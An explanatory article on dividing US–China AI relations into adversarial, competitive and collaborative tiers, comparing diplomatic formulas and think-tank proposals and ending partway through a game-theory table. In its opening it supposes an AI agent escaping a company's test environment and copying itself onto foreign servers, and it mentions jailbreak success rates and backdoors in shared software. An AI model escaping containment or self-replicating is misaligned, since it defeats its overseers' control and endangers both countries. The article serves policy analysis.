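# Dividing US–China AI Relations into Adversarial, Competitive and Collaborative Areas

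## What is a three-tier framework, and where does the idea come from?

A three-tier framework sorts the areas of a relationship between two states into adversarial, competitive and collaborative tiers, and each tier has its own rules. Western governments have described their relations with China in roughly this way since at least 2019. More recently, some diplomats, scholars and commentators have proposed doing the same for artificial intelligence, where the United States and China are each other's main rival but could also suffer from each other's accidents. The alternative, a single policy for all of AI, is awkward, as a hypothetical case shows.

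Suppose an official in Washington has three cases to handle. An American company wants a licence to sell ten thousand advanced AI chips to a cloud provider in Shenzhen. Hospitals in Boston and Shanghai want to pool their scans to train a model that spots early tumours. A network operator in Singapore reports that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, has escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and is copying itself onto servers in China and the United States. If the official's only rule is to keep AI away from China, they can refuse the chip sale, but they must also block the hospitals' project and will have nobody in Beijing to call about the agent. A rule of openness would allow the project and the call, but it would also require the official to approve the chip sale, and some of those chips may end up training models for the Chinese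 armed forces.

### The three tiers

In an adversarial area, each side tries to deny the other a capability or to gain the means to harm it. The chip sale belongs here if Washington's aim is to keep China from training powerful models at all. The AI tools that each side's military hackers prepare for use against the other's networks also belong here.

In a competitive area, each side tries to do better than the other within limits both can accept. For example, an American and a Chinese company might both bid to supply a language model to a bank in Jakarta. One of them loses the contract, but neither government treats the result as an attack. If one bidder stole the other's model, or a government threatened the bank, that would go beyond ordinary competition.

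A collaborative area is one in which the two sides act together, either for a shared gain or to avoid a shared loss. The hospital project is an example of the first and the runaway agent of the second, so they are less alike than their shared category implies.

### Two kinds of collaboration

The hospitals are negotiating to gain something. They need to agree on how to handle patient data, how to split the costs, who owns the finished model, and who may sell it. They can spend two years on this, because if the talks collapse, each side loses only the benefit it hoped for. Doctors and engineers do most of the work, and the governments mainly need to permit it.

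The runaway agent is an example of a systemic failure, an AI-related breakdown that spreads across systems or borders and harms both countries, whoever caused it. There is no product to own in this case. The two governments need a hotline staffed at all hours, a prior understanding of which incidents warrant a call, and the willingness to share embarrassing facts within hours. Goodwill helps but is not essential. The arrangement has to work when relations are at their worst, because that is when strange network activity looks most like an attack.

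Rivalry also affects the two kinds differently. Political scientists use the term relative gains for what a state gains compared with its rival, rather than in total. In a simple model, a project is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to a state, where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is the weight the state puts on falling behind. If the tumour model brings the United States 3 units of benefit and China 5, its value to Washington is 3 − 2*k*, which is negative when *k* exceeds 1.5. A government that puts that much weight on falling behind will turn down a medical advance it would otherwise want.

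If the runaway agent threatens each country with a loss of 10, stopping it is worth 10 to both. The difference is zero, so *k* has no effect and even bitter rivals should cooperate. But if China would lose 10 and the United States only 6, stopping the agent is worth 6 − 4*k* to Washington, and a government with *k* above 1.5 would do nothing. The numbers are made up, but the argument for cooperation does depend on the two countries being roughly equally exposed. Whether a given failure would expose them roughly equally is a factual question that no framework settles in advance.

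### Terms and the state of play

Much of the difficulty in sorting AI comes from dual use, which means that the same knowledge or technology can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones. The chips in the Shenzhen order could train a tumour detector or a targeting system. A model that finds software flaws can help a defender patch them or an attacker exploit them.

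Governments often respond with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or other technology to another country. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has export controls too. The *EU-China Relations factsheet* (2023) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, listed Chinese controls on critical raw materials among the irritants in the EU-China relationship.

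A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule written for "frontier models" therefore covers different systems from one year to the next.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only outside experts. Because Track 2 participants cannot commit a government to anything, they are freer to try out an idea before any government has to defend it.

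As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these trail the American frontier by some months. Outsiders cannot measure the gap exactly because leading companies also hold stronger models that they have not released. Washington has a lead to protect, but it is small enough that Beijing has good reason to think it can catch up. With the two countries this close, a serious AI failure could start in either one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

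### The formula in diplomacy

The division into tiers is older than its use for AI, and the early versions differ in ways that matter in practice.

The European Commission's *EU-China* (2019), a strategy paper published jointly with the EU's foreign-policy chief in March 2019, gave China four roles at once, "in different policy areas". China was a cooperation partner with closely aligned objectives, a negotiating partner with whom the EU had to find a balance of interests, an economic competitor for technological leadership, and a "systemic rival" with a different model of government. By December 2023 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, had shortened the list to partner, competitor and rival, the version most people now know. The dropped role, negotiating partner, is arguably the one most needed for AI. Two governments that disagree about military AI can still negotiate limits on it, which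 is neither a joint project nor a contest.

In the same paragraph, the Commission also recommended that the EU "use linkages across different policy areas and sectors" to gain leverage. This is known as issue linkage, which means making a concession in one area depend on what happens in another. It works against keeping the tiers separate, which means continuing talks or joint work in one area regardless of disputes in another. A government can therefore sort its relations with China into areas and still intend to use one area as leverage in another.

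Chinese officials have often criticised the European approach as contradictory, according to the Brussels economics institute Bruegel. The criticism would be fair if the European Commission had called China a partner and a rival on the same matter, but the Commission said the labels applied to different policy areas. That only partly answers the criticism, because a single area can involve both cooperation and disagreement. On climate, the Commission called China a strategic partner and then complained that it was building coal-fired power stations in many countries.

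European politicians have since become less satisfied with the formula. China Observers' *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China* reports that the European Parliament resolved in early 2026 that it "remains a useful analytical framework" but is "insufficient as a long-term strategic orientation". The Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions* reports that the EU's ambassador in Beijing, Jorge Toledo, still used the formula of partnership, competition and systemic rivalry when he opened a conference there in 2026.

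The terms adversarial, competitive and collaborative come from Antony Blinken, US Secretary of State under President Biden. In *A Foreign Policy for the American People*, Blinken (2021) said the relationship with China would be "competitive when it should be", collaborative when possible and adversarial when necessary. The wording resembles the European Commission's, but Blinken divided the relationship by occasion ("when"), whereas the Commission had done so by subject. An official could not tell from the speech which approach applies to medical data or to chips.

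Blinken discussed AI elsewhere in that speech, under technology, which was the seventh of eight priorities. China was the eighth. Blinken described the leading powers as racing to develop AI and quantum computing, and proposed working with America's "friends and partners" on "guardrails against misuse". Collaboration with China was possible in principle, but Blinken did not suggest it in the passage on AI.

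A year later, in *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, Blinken (2022) summed up the strategy in another three words, "invest, align, compete", which people sometimes confuse with the first set. He meant that the United States would invest in its strength at home, align with allies, and use both to compete with China. The words describe what the United States would do to compete, and do not divide the relationship into areas. In *Blinken lays out three-part U.S. approach to China. But what's missing?* (2022), analysts at the United States Institute of Peace, a research body that Congress founded, named "collaborate" as the possible missing fourth pillar, and added that Beijing had shown little interest in collaborating.

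The older idea survived later in the speech. Blinken named climate, pandemics, arms control, narcotics, food supply and the world economy as matters for joint work, and argued that "no country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences". This plainly separates the tiers, and is close to the opposite of the Commission's advice on linkages. He left AI off that list and named it instead among the fields in which America should invest because Beijing was determined to lead them. He discussed crisis communications with Beijing in the passage on military deterrence, reasoning that only an unintended conflict would be worse than an intended one. A hotline for AI failures would have more in common with those communications than with joint work on climate, since it is a form of cooperation that adversaries want because they are adversaries.

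Britain has also tried to base its China policy on such a formula, and ministers have had to defend it before Parliament. According to the SOAS China Institute's *UK China Policy Under Labour* (2023), David Lammy, then Labour's foreign affairs spokesman in opposition, proposed three Cs in a pamphlet that year: compete, challenge and cooperate. Lammy became Foreign Secretary in 2024 and flew to Beijing that October. The UK government's press release for the trip, *Foreign Secretary visits China*, described the policy as co-operation where possible, competition where necessary and "challenging where we must". "Challenge" is milder than Blinken's "adversarial". It covered complaints about human rights and Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine, but did not include trying to deny China a capability.

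During that visit, the BBC asked in *Labour tiptoes nervously towards a China policy* whether "compete" meant banning Chinese electric cars, whether "challenge" meant restricting the Chinese students whose fees British universities depend on, and whether "cooperate" meant sharing private medical research to help prevent a pandemic. The government had no public answer. It had ordered an audit of the whole relationship, but most of the detail stayed secret when Lammy presented the results to Parliament in June 2025, in the UK government's *China audit*. The government had also dropped "compete" from its slogan, saying that Britain would now "cooperate where we can" and "challenge where we must".

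Critics objected to the lack of direction. Charles Parton, a fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, called the three words an "uninformative slogan" in *A Policy of Omertà on China Policy is No Longer Tenable*. Parton pointed out that very few civil servants have the clearance to read a secret strategy, so departments with different aims could hardly follow it consistently. In *Is China friend or foe to the UK?*, Matthews (2025) called for policies that specify where engagement with China is valuable, how far it should go, and where to limit or avoid it. Matthews warned that without them, one part of government would pursue trade while another guarded against threats, and their policies would contradict each other. Lammy argued that publishing the detail would damage national interests. That is a reasonable argument for keeping particular countermeasures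 secret, but a weaker one for concealing which areas are open to engagement. Matthews also noted that Germany had published a far more detailed strategy despite the risk of a backlash from Beijing and Washington.

By the summer of 2026, the vagueness was harming businesses. At a hearing published as the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, told ministers that companies could not tell the "green zone" from the "red zone" and were giving up legitimate business out of caution. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, admitted that he disagreed with the two-part slogan and wanted "compete" back. Another committee member suggested a traffic-light system. Bryant replied that it "might be useful, but it might be unachievable", since official views change and a company might rely on one that was six months out of date. Six months is about the time between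 generations of AI models.

Bryant's senior official, Kate Joseph, doubted that it made sense to judge the safety of whole sectors, because the benefits and security risks differ from case to case. Parton and Matthews had asked for the tiers to be filled in, but if Joseph is right, sectors are too broad to sort into them. Within "AI for medicine", for example, one hospital project may share nothing more sensitive than anonymous scans, while another may send genetic data and advanced chips across the border.

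## Who proposes to divide AI relations this way, and what do they put in each tier?

The AI version of the three-tier framework comes from a family of proposals that American and Chinese writers have published since 2019, not from a single author. The familiar list, with medicine and cybersecurity as joint work and systemic failure as a shared interest, combines items from several of these proposals. Few of the writers use all three tiers. Most separate rivalry from joint work without saying how hostile the rivalry may become. Several also avoid Kate Joseph's objection that whole sectors are too broad to judge by placing parts of the same sector in different tiers.

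### Early lists

*US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2019 paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposed that the two governments jointly identify where cooperation would benefit both and where they would have to manage a conflict of interest. Success in the areas of cooperation would make each side more confident about handling the conflicts. The paper grouped its examples under four headings: military and security, trade, politics, and society.

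The first three headings mostly cover dangers. Brookings saw the greatest risk of miscalculation in military AI, because machines might escalate a clash in the South China Sea before people could intervene. It therefore wanted direct official talks on military AI and agreed limits on its use in warfare. In trade, it feared that the world would split into American and Chinese technological spheres, limiting how far companies from either country could expand. In politics, it worried about AI-driven interference in elections. It recommended agreed limits on that too, and recalled that Presidents Obama and Xi had promised in 2015 not to sponsor the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. Since reports suggested that China had already resumed such theft, Brookings thought talks on political interference might have to start at Track 2.

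Nearly all the joint work comes under "society", and health care is the main example. The United States and China have the world's two largest health-care markets and ageing populations, so both would gain from AI that reads medical images, helps find cures and identifies the most efficient care. Brookings also suggested sharing data and expertise on weather modelling, energy use, education and illegal fishing, and setting joint standards for products such as driverless cars. For sensitive technology, it favoured the approach that Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, had called "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few key technologies closely and leaving the rest open.

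A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019), another Washington think tank, proposed a similar division that December. It supported official talks on nuclear command, military AI and AI safety, and joint work by researchers and companies on applications, but it set a much higher bar for sharing data and software. Brookings had recommended sharing data, and the difference matters for projects such as the shared tumour model, which depend on pooled scans.

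### Competing on capability, cooperating on danger

By 2025, American authors sought cooperation mainly on the dangers of AI and much less on its uses. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) gives the simplest rule. It calls the contest over models, biotechnology, advanced materials and robotics "natural and healthy", and reserves cooperation for failures whose harm crosses borders. Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American policy institute, and wrote the article for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

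Under this rule, each country deals with driverless car crashes on its own roads, whether in Shenzhen or San Francisco. Castro treats biased algorithms, privacy and deepfakes in domestic politics the same way. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere, whichever country built it. The rule adds a category that the three-tier framework lacks, for problems that each country can handle without competing or cooperating with the other.

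To address dangers that cross borders, Castro proposed a shared record of safety incidents and joint red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The two countries could also study how to stop people from disabling a model's safeguards and how to detect a leaked model. Castro compared this to joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on securing nuclear material, and argued that such work needs technical competence but no trust. That is hard to accept for red-teaming, because a team that discovers how to make a model write malicious code has also discovered a method of attack.

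In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest that the two countries share their methods of looking for risks but not their findings. For example, each country might test whether AI makes it easier to produce a dangerous compound. Researchers with different levels of expertise would work in a secure laboratory, some with a model's help and some with published literature alone, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. American and Chinese scientists could compare their laboratory precautions and choice of substitutes, but would not reveal how their experts got the model to help.

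They drew a similar line for safeguards. The two sides could discuss filters and usage restrictions, which work from outside the model, but not measures that require access to its inner workings, because discussing those might help a rival build better models. The line is clear enough for an official to apply, but it rules out much of the research into why a model misbehaves, which often depends on looking inside it.

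Knight and Singer argued that China has further to go than the United States on safety. They cited US government research in which a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard techniques for getting round safeguards worked on DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. The tested model dates from May 2025 and the testers worked for one of the two rivals, so the figures are weak evidence about Chinese models in late 2026. But they do explain why Knight and Singer's proposal requires China to invest in its own testing, without which it would have little to exchange. Knight and Singer acknowledged that China had begun to do so. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

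The emphasis had also changed at Brookings, where Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* (2026) called for the two countries to compete vigorously while working together against AI-enabled attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Both countries are potential targets, so it matters less which one gains more from cooperation here than it does in medicine.

Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, argues that the United States must outcompete China "on the technology itself" and work with it on the risks. Gina Raimondo ran chip export controls against China as President Biden's commerce secretary, so not all supporters of cooperation oppose the controls. Two weeks later, in a New Delhi speech reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), she said that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone,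 and called for common standards.

The Trump administration has described its policy in similar terms. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences as they compete for supremacy and reduce shared risks. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to what Knight and Singer had proposed seven months earlier.

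### A shared layer inside every product

In a September 2025 New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Thomas Friedman asked for much deeper cooperation. He drew heavily on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Under their approach, which they call "co-opetition", the two countries would compete for the best AI and cooperate on a common mechanism to prevent deepfake warfare, rogue autonomous systems and runaway misinformation.

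Their argument starts from trade. Friedman imagines that the world's best artificial hip is Chinese and contains Chinese AI that constantly collects data about the patient's body. Few Americans would accept the implant without some assurance about what the AI might do. As AI spreads into cars, jet engines and power grids, every product raises the worry that led Washington to threaten to ban TikTok. Friedman jokes that the two countries will eventually be able to trade only American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce.

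Mundie proposes a "trust adjudicator", a component in every AI system that would check each action before the system takes it. It would first apply written laws, such as those against theft, fraud and murder. Where no law applied, it would use widely shared moral beliefs. Three working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, and countries that rejected the rules could not trade with the trusted zone or connect to it.

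Friedman's proposal does not sort AI into areas. Every product that contains AI, like the artificial hip, would be a competitive product with a jointly designed component inside it. The two countries would therefore have to agree on much more than under Castro's plan, starting with which laws the component enforces. Friedman mentions prohibitions that all major economies share, but also says that AI should follow the rules of its host country, which in China include political censorship. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, had already given the likely American response in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024): "We are not going to help Beijing red-team their censorship systems."

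The technical evidence is also thin. Mundie and colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning. Friedman describes this as a small experiment that showed promise, but gives no results. He concedes that the plan may be impossible.

### Red lines and a cooperation list

The Chinese proposal closest to the three-tier framework is Zhang Yue's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, which the financial news service Yicai Global published on 2 November 2026. Zhang thinks it is unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in advanced chips, frontier models, industrial policy or military technology, but unnecessary to treat all AI as a matter of national security. Zhang proposes a tiered framework of "competitive red lines and a cooperation list".

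Behind the red lines, strict restrictions would remain on military AI, tools for attacking critical infrastructure, advanced chip design and other highly sensitive technologies. A Chinese outlet printed this list despite Beijing's complaints about American chip controls, although a restriction on chip design is narrower than the American restrictions on chip sales. The cooperation list covers AI safety, basic science, technical standards, intellectual property, energy-efficient computing and global development.

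Zhang considers safety and crisis communication the most practical items. In one of Zhang's examples, which resembles the runaway agent, the two governments would need to find out whether a malfunction, a crime or an act of state caused an incident. In another, companies might need a channel to warn one another quickly about a flaw in a frontier model that endangered users worldwide.

Zhang wants the two countries to recognise each other's standards for watermarking, labelling AI-generated content, privacy protection and safety testing. The case for this is commercial, since Chinese companies entering the American market may face different tests from American companies entering China, which raises costs for both.

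The suggested areas for scientific collaboration are extreme-weather forecasting, energy-storage materials, clean energy, basic mathematics and astronomical data. Military uses and attacks on infrastructure are explicitly excluded. This exclusion covers how the two sides use their results but doesn't specify which models they may use. A model strong enough to help with mathematical research is likely to be a frontier model, and Zhang puts frontier models in the competitive tier.

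Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing offered a longer list in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun would limit military cooperation to principles, because verification is difficult and trust is low. It would start from the November 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons. The two countries could encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt that agreement, and perhaps extend it to other strategic weapons.

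Sun sees room for joint work in almost every area outside the military, including loss of control over advanced systems, AI-related biosecurity, deepfakes, unemployment, climate monitoring, public health warnings, farming and basic education. Sun hopes a focus on risk would turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". Sun expects cooperation to improve the relationship a little, whereas Castro expects rivalry to continue unchanged alongside safety work.

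### Types of relationship based on risk

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), a Chinese-language paper from Peking University, Qi Haotian (2025) replaces the choice between competition and cooperation with two questions about risk. The first is how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The second is how identifiable the risk is, meaning how likely people are to detect it. Testing can often reveal a software error or a data leak early. A risk that emerges over years, or from several AI systems interacting in unfamiliar conditions, is much harder to detect.

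The answers give four types of relationship:

| | Severe risk | Milder risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Risk control: limited cooperation to prevent disaster | Joint development: open cooperation for shared gain |
| **Hard to identify** | Contest: arms racing and technology restrictions | Cautious separation: little contact, some decoupling |

Qi argues that countries can build expectations around a danger they both recognise, even without trust. When they cannot see a danger clearly, they suspect each other's intentions. The severity of the danger then determines how far they cooperate or compete. Qi's main example of risk control is AI in nuclear weapons, while examples of joint development include smart factories, climate analysis and epidemic forecasting. Qi classes cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the US–China race in language models as contest. Cautious separation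 covers AI's use of electricity, where most countries make their own arrangements because the danger seems neither urgent nor clear.

Two countries may also disagree about how severe a risk is. If both can identify it, the country that considers it mild will seek cooperation while the other takes precautions. Qi's example is data security, which China and the EU treat as a serious risk and the United States regulates more loosely. If the risk is hard to identify, their security measures will be unequal and friction will increase. Relationships can also change type. Better testing could reveal a hidden military risk and turn a contest into risk control, and a technical breakthrough could do the opposite.

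This proposal gives the fullest explanation of why each area belongs in its tier, but the evidence for it is modest. Qi illustrates risk control outside the military with the EU's agreements with Japan and with Canada. These governments are friendly and might have cooperated anyway, so the examples don't show whether risk led them to cooperate. A German–Chinese factory project is a better test, though the United States is not a party to it.

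Qi's placement of military AI also raises doubts. Qi names command and decision systems as typical of the contest because their risks are hard to identify, yet counts AI in nuclear weapons as identifiable enough for risk control. Nuclear risks may be easier to identify, but without an independent measure, a risk might be called identifiable because countries have already agreed on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) are among the papers that look for more practical ways to choose.

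### The proposals compared

In the table below, "rivalry" covers both competition and hostility because most authors do not separate them. "Joint" means joint work, "rules" means agreed limits or safety rules without a shared project, and "split" means an author puts different parts of an area in different tiers. A dash means the author does not clearly place the area.

| Proposal | Chips | Building frontier models | Military AI | Cyber | Medicine | Science | Standards and testing | Systemic failures |
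|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2019 | – | – | rules | rules | joint | joint | joint | – |
| Qi, 2025 | rivalry | rivalry | split | rivalry | split | joint | joint | split |
| Friedman and Mundie, 2025 | – | rivalry | – | joint | split | – | joint | joint |
| Castro, 2025 | – | rivalry | – | joint | rivalry | rivalry | split | joint |
| Knight and Singer, 2026 | – | rivalry | – | joint | – | – | joint | joint |
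| Sun, 2026 | – | – | rules | – | joint | joint | joint | joint |
| Raimondo, 2026 | – | rivalry | – | – | – | – | joint | joint |
| Zhang, 2026 | rivalry | rivalry | rivalry | split | – | joint | joint | joint |

The authors agree most about frontier models and systemic failures. All who assign the building of frontier models to a tier treat it as a matter of rivalry, and all who assign systemic failures to one want at least some joint work on them. They agree less about which dangers are shared. Castro leaves deepfakes in domestic politics to each country, but Sun and Knight and Singer count deepfakes among the dangers that cross borders.

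Medicine has less support as an area for collaboration than its reputation suggests. Only one of the eight proposals, from Brookings, calls for joint research on diagnosis and cures. Sun lists public health warnings and disease forecasting, which require less sharing of patient data. Qi considers medical care a severe risk because a wrong diagnosis can kill and a leak can expose many patients. Qi therefore recommends common safety rules for medical care but places epidemic forecasting under joint development. Castro lists biotechnology as a field where the two countries compete directly. All four positions could be right because they concern different activities.

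Castro treats advanced materials as part of the competition. Zhang wants joint research on energy-storage materials, which the same laboratory might study alongside other advanced materials.

Authors who see cyber as joint work are mostly thinking of criminals and terrorists, while Qi is thinking of the two states attacking each other. Sheehan covers both in the Axios article, saying that the two countries may use malware on each other but "don't want random people on the street doing it". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, explains that dual use makes these threats hard to separate, because many dangerous uses of AI are also valuable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Zhang's division is the most workable of the eight because it sorts activities within cyber, putting attack tools behind the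 red lines and incident warnings on the cooperation list.

The proposals differ on whether to restrict military AI or hold talks about it. Brookings wanted official talks because the danger was greatest in this area. Sun would settle for principles, since trust is lowest there, and Zhang puts military AI behind the red lines. These positions are compatible if "restriction" means that neither side shares military technology, because the two governments could still agree on who may fire their weapons.

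Only Qi and Zhang, both writing from China, place chips in a tier. The American authors mostly take the export controls for granted, but the controls are a central grievance in China. A proposal that leaves them out may be easier to agree on in Washington, but Chinese officials are likely to raise them anyway.

Recent Chinese proposals also tend to define cooperation more broadly. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, calls for the two countries to advance AI "development and governance" together. Castro's proposal and Knight and Singer's would limit cooperation to governance, or only the safety part of it, and leave development to competition. Each preference suits its country's position, since a long list of joint projects would give China more access to technology and markets, while a short one would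 protect America's lead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds a similar contrast in the AI plans the two governments released in July 2025. The American plan's title includes the phrase "winning the race", while Chinese official language stresses international cooperation, probably out of both conviction and diplomatic strategy.

Nationality does not explain all the differences between the Chinese and American versions. The 2019 Brookings list was almost as broad as Sun's, so the American position seems to have narrowed as the rivalry grew. Audience may also explain part of the difference, since Qi, writing in Chinese for other scholars, is more pessimistic than Zhang and Sun, whose articles appeared in English.

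Most of the proposals include cooperation on risk, which also has critics in both countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, called the American focus on catastrophic risk in talks with China "counterproductive" because it leaves China free to win over other countries with a more positive vision of AI. In China, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, as quoted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Knight and Singer's limits on sharing would not remove that suspicion, because those limits are meant to protect the American lead.

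## How can one decide which tier an area belongs in?

The eight proposals disagree partly because most of their authors placed each area by judgement. Researchers have tried several more systematic methods. They have rated what could go wrong if rivals worked together on a given topic, and compared policy documents to find worries the two countries share. Others have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on someone else's choices, to examine whether each government would keep its side of an arrangement.

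### Rating the risks of joint research

In April 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues at Western universities and research institutes published *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They looked for four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country.

Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is meant to improve its behavior, but it also makes the model more capable. Joint research might also help the rival in particular, which worries whichever country is ahead. It might expose secrets outside AI, since estimating what an AI-driven cyberattack would do to a country's networks requires studying those networks closely. Finally, a partner might abuse its access, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into shared software.

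Bucknall and colleagues then rated four kinds of research against these risks. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

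| | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| **Verification** | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

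Protocols are best suited to collaboration because agreeing on them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. If American and Chinese officials settle what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it, neither side learns how to build a better model or gains access to the other's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted internationally and that foreign companies must follow in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

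Verification suits collaboration because it tests a claim already made, and the two sides can agree in advance exactly what inspectors may check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see how the operator guards it, and a partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

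Evaluations are riskier because a good evaluator tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, helps testers, but it also made models better at many tasks. Tests for dangerous knowledge add another risk because experts in biological weapons may have to reveal some of what they know to design them. A test of how often a model states falsehoods doesn't carry that risk. Shared infrastructure has the worst ratings because a computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model. However, a partner is more likely to notice misuse on a shared cluster.

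These ratings help separate some of the earlier proposals. Castro's joint red-teaming is a form of evaluation and is riskiest if each side opens its models to the other. Knight and Singer's exchange of laboratory precautions is closer to a protocol. It also needs less from the two governments, which could adopt the same precautions separately without running joint experiments.

The ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues, none of whom worked at a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might rate data-centre inspections as more dangerous, because inspectors could learn which chips China has and perhaps how it obtained them. The ratings also leave out the benefits of cooperation. A topic can be safe to discuss because there is little to learn from it, so a low risk rating supports permitting joint work but doesn't show that the work is worth starting.

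### Looking for shared concerns

In May 2025 Siddiqui and a different group of colleagues published *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which looks for topics that both countries already take seriously. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved any disagreements between their judgments by discussion.

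| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
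| **Weak** | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on uncontroversial matters, such as the need for AI systems to work reliably. On more sensitive subjects, the two countries sometimes use similar words for different concerns. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, which it treated as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the concern was instead how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A model could therefore pass a Chinese test and fail an American one if it refused to discuss chemicals directly but could still help with the steps of making a weapon.

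Siddiqui and colleagues recommended a different forum for each kind of topic:

- Officials would discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups.
- Standards bodies would work on reliability and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products.
- Companies would cooperate on watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content.
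- Outside experts would compare newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of training computation.

The first of these recommendations conflicts with the risk ratings. Tests for capabilities that threaten national security are among the riskiest for rivals to work on together, yet Siddiqui and colleagues think the two governments should discuss them. They want officials to agree on which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, which officials can do without revealing how their own side runs its tests. Tracing AI-generated content does fairly well by both methods, since the countries partly agree on its importance and Bucknall and colleagues count it as a form of verification.

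The American half of this evidence is now dated, because much of it came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets the renaming of "safety" institutions as a sign that American policymakers now treat AI less as a shared risk and more as a source of competitive advantage. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. Even so, Bessent's remarks in November 2026 showed that one of the recommended topics, the testing of advanced models, has survived the change of government.

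### When is it worth sharing a warning?

Two governments can agree that a topic is safe and important and still break their promises. Suppose each sometimes discovers a dangerous flaw in its AI models that may also affect the other's, and must decide whether to warn the other. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Washington's comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | Beijing shares | Beijing withholds |
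|---|---|---|
| **Washington shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
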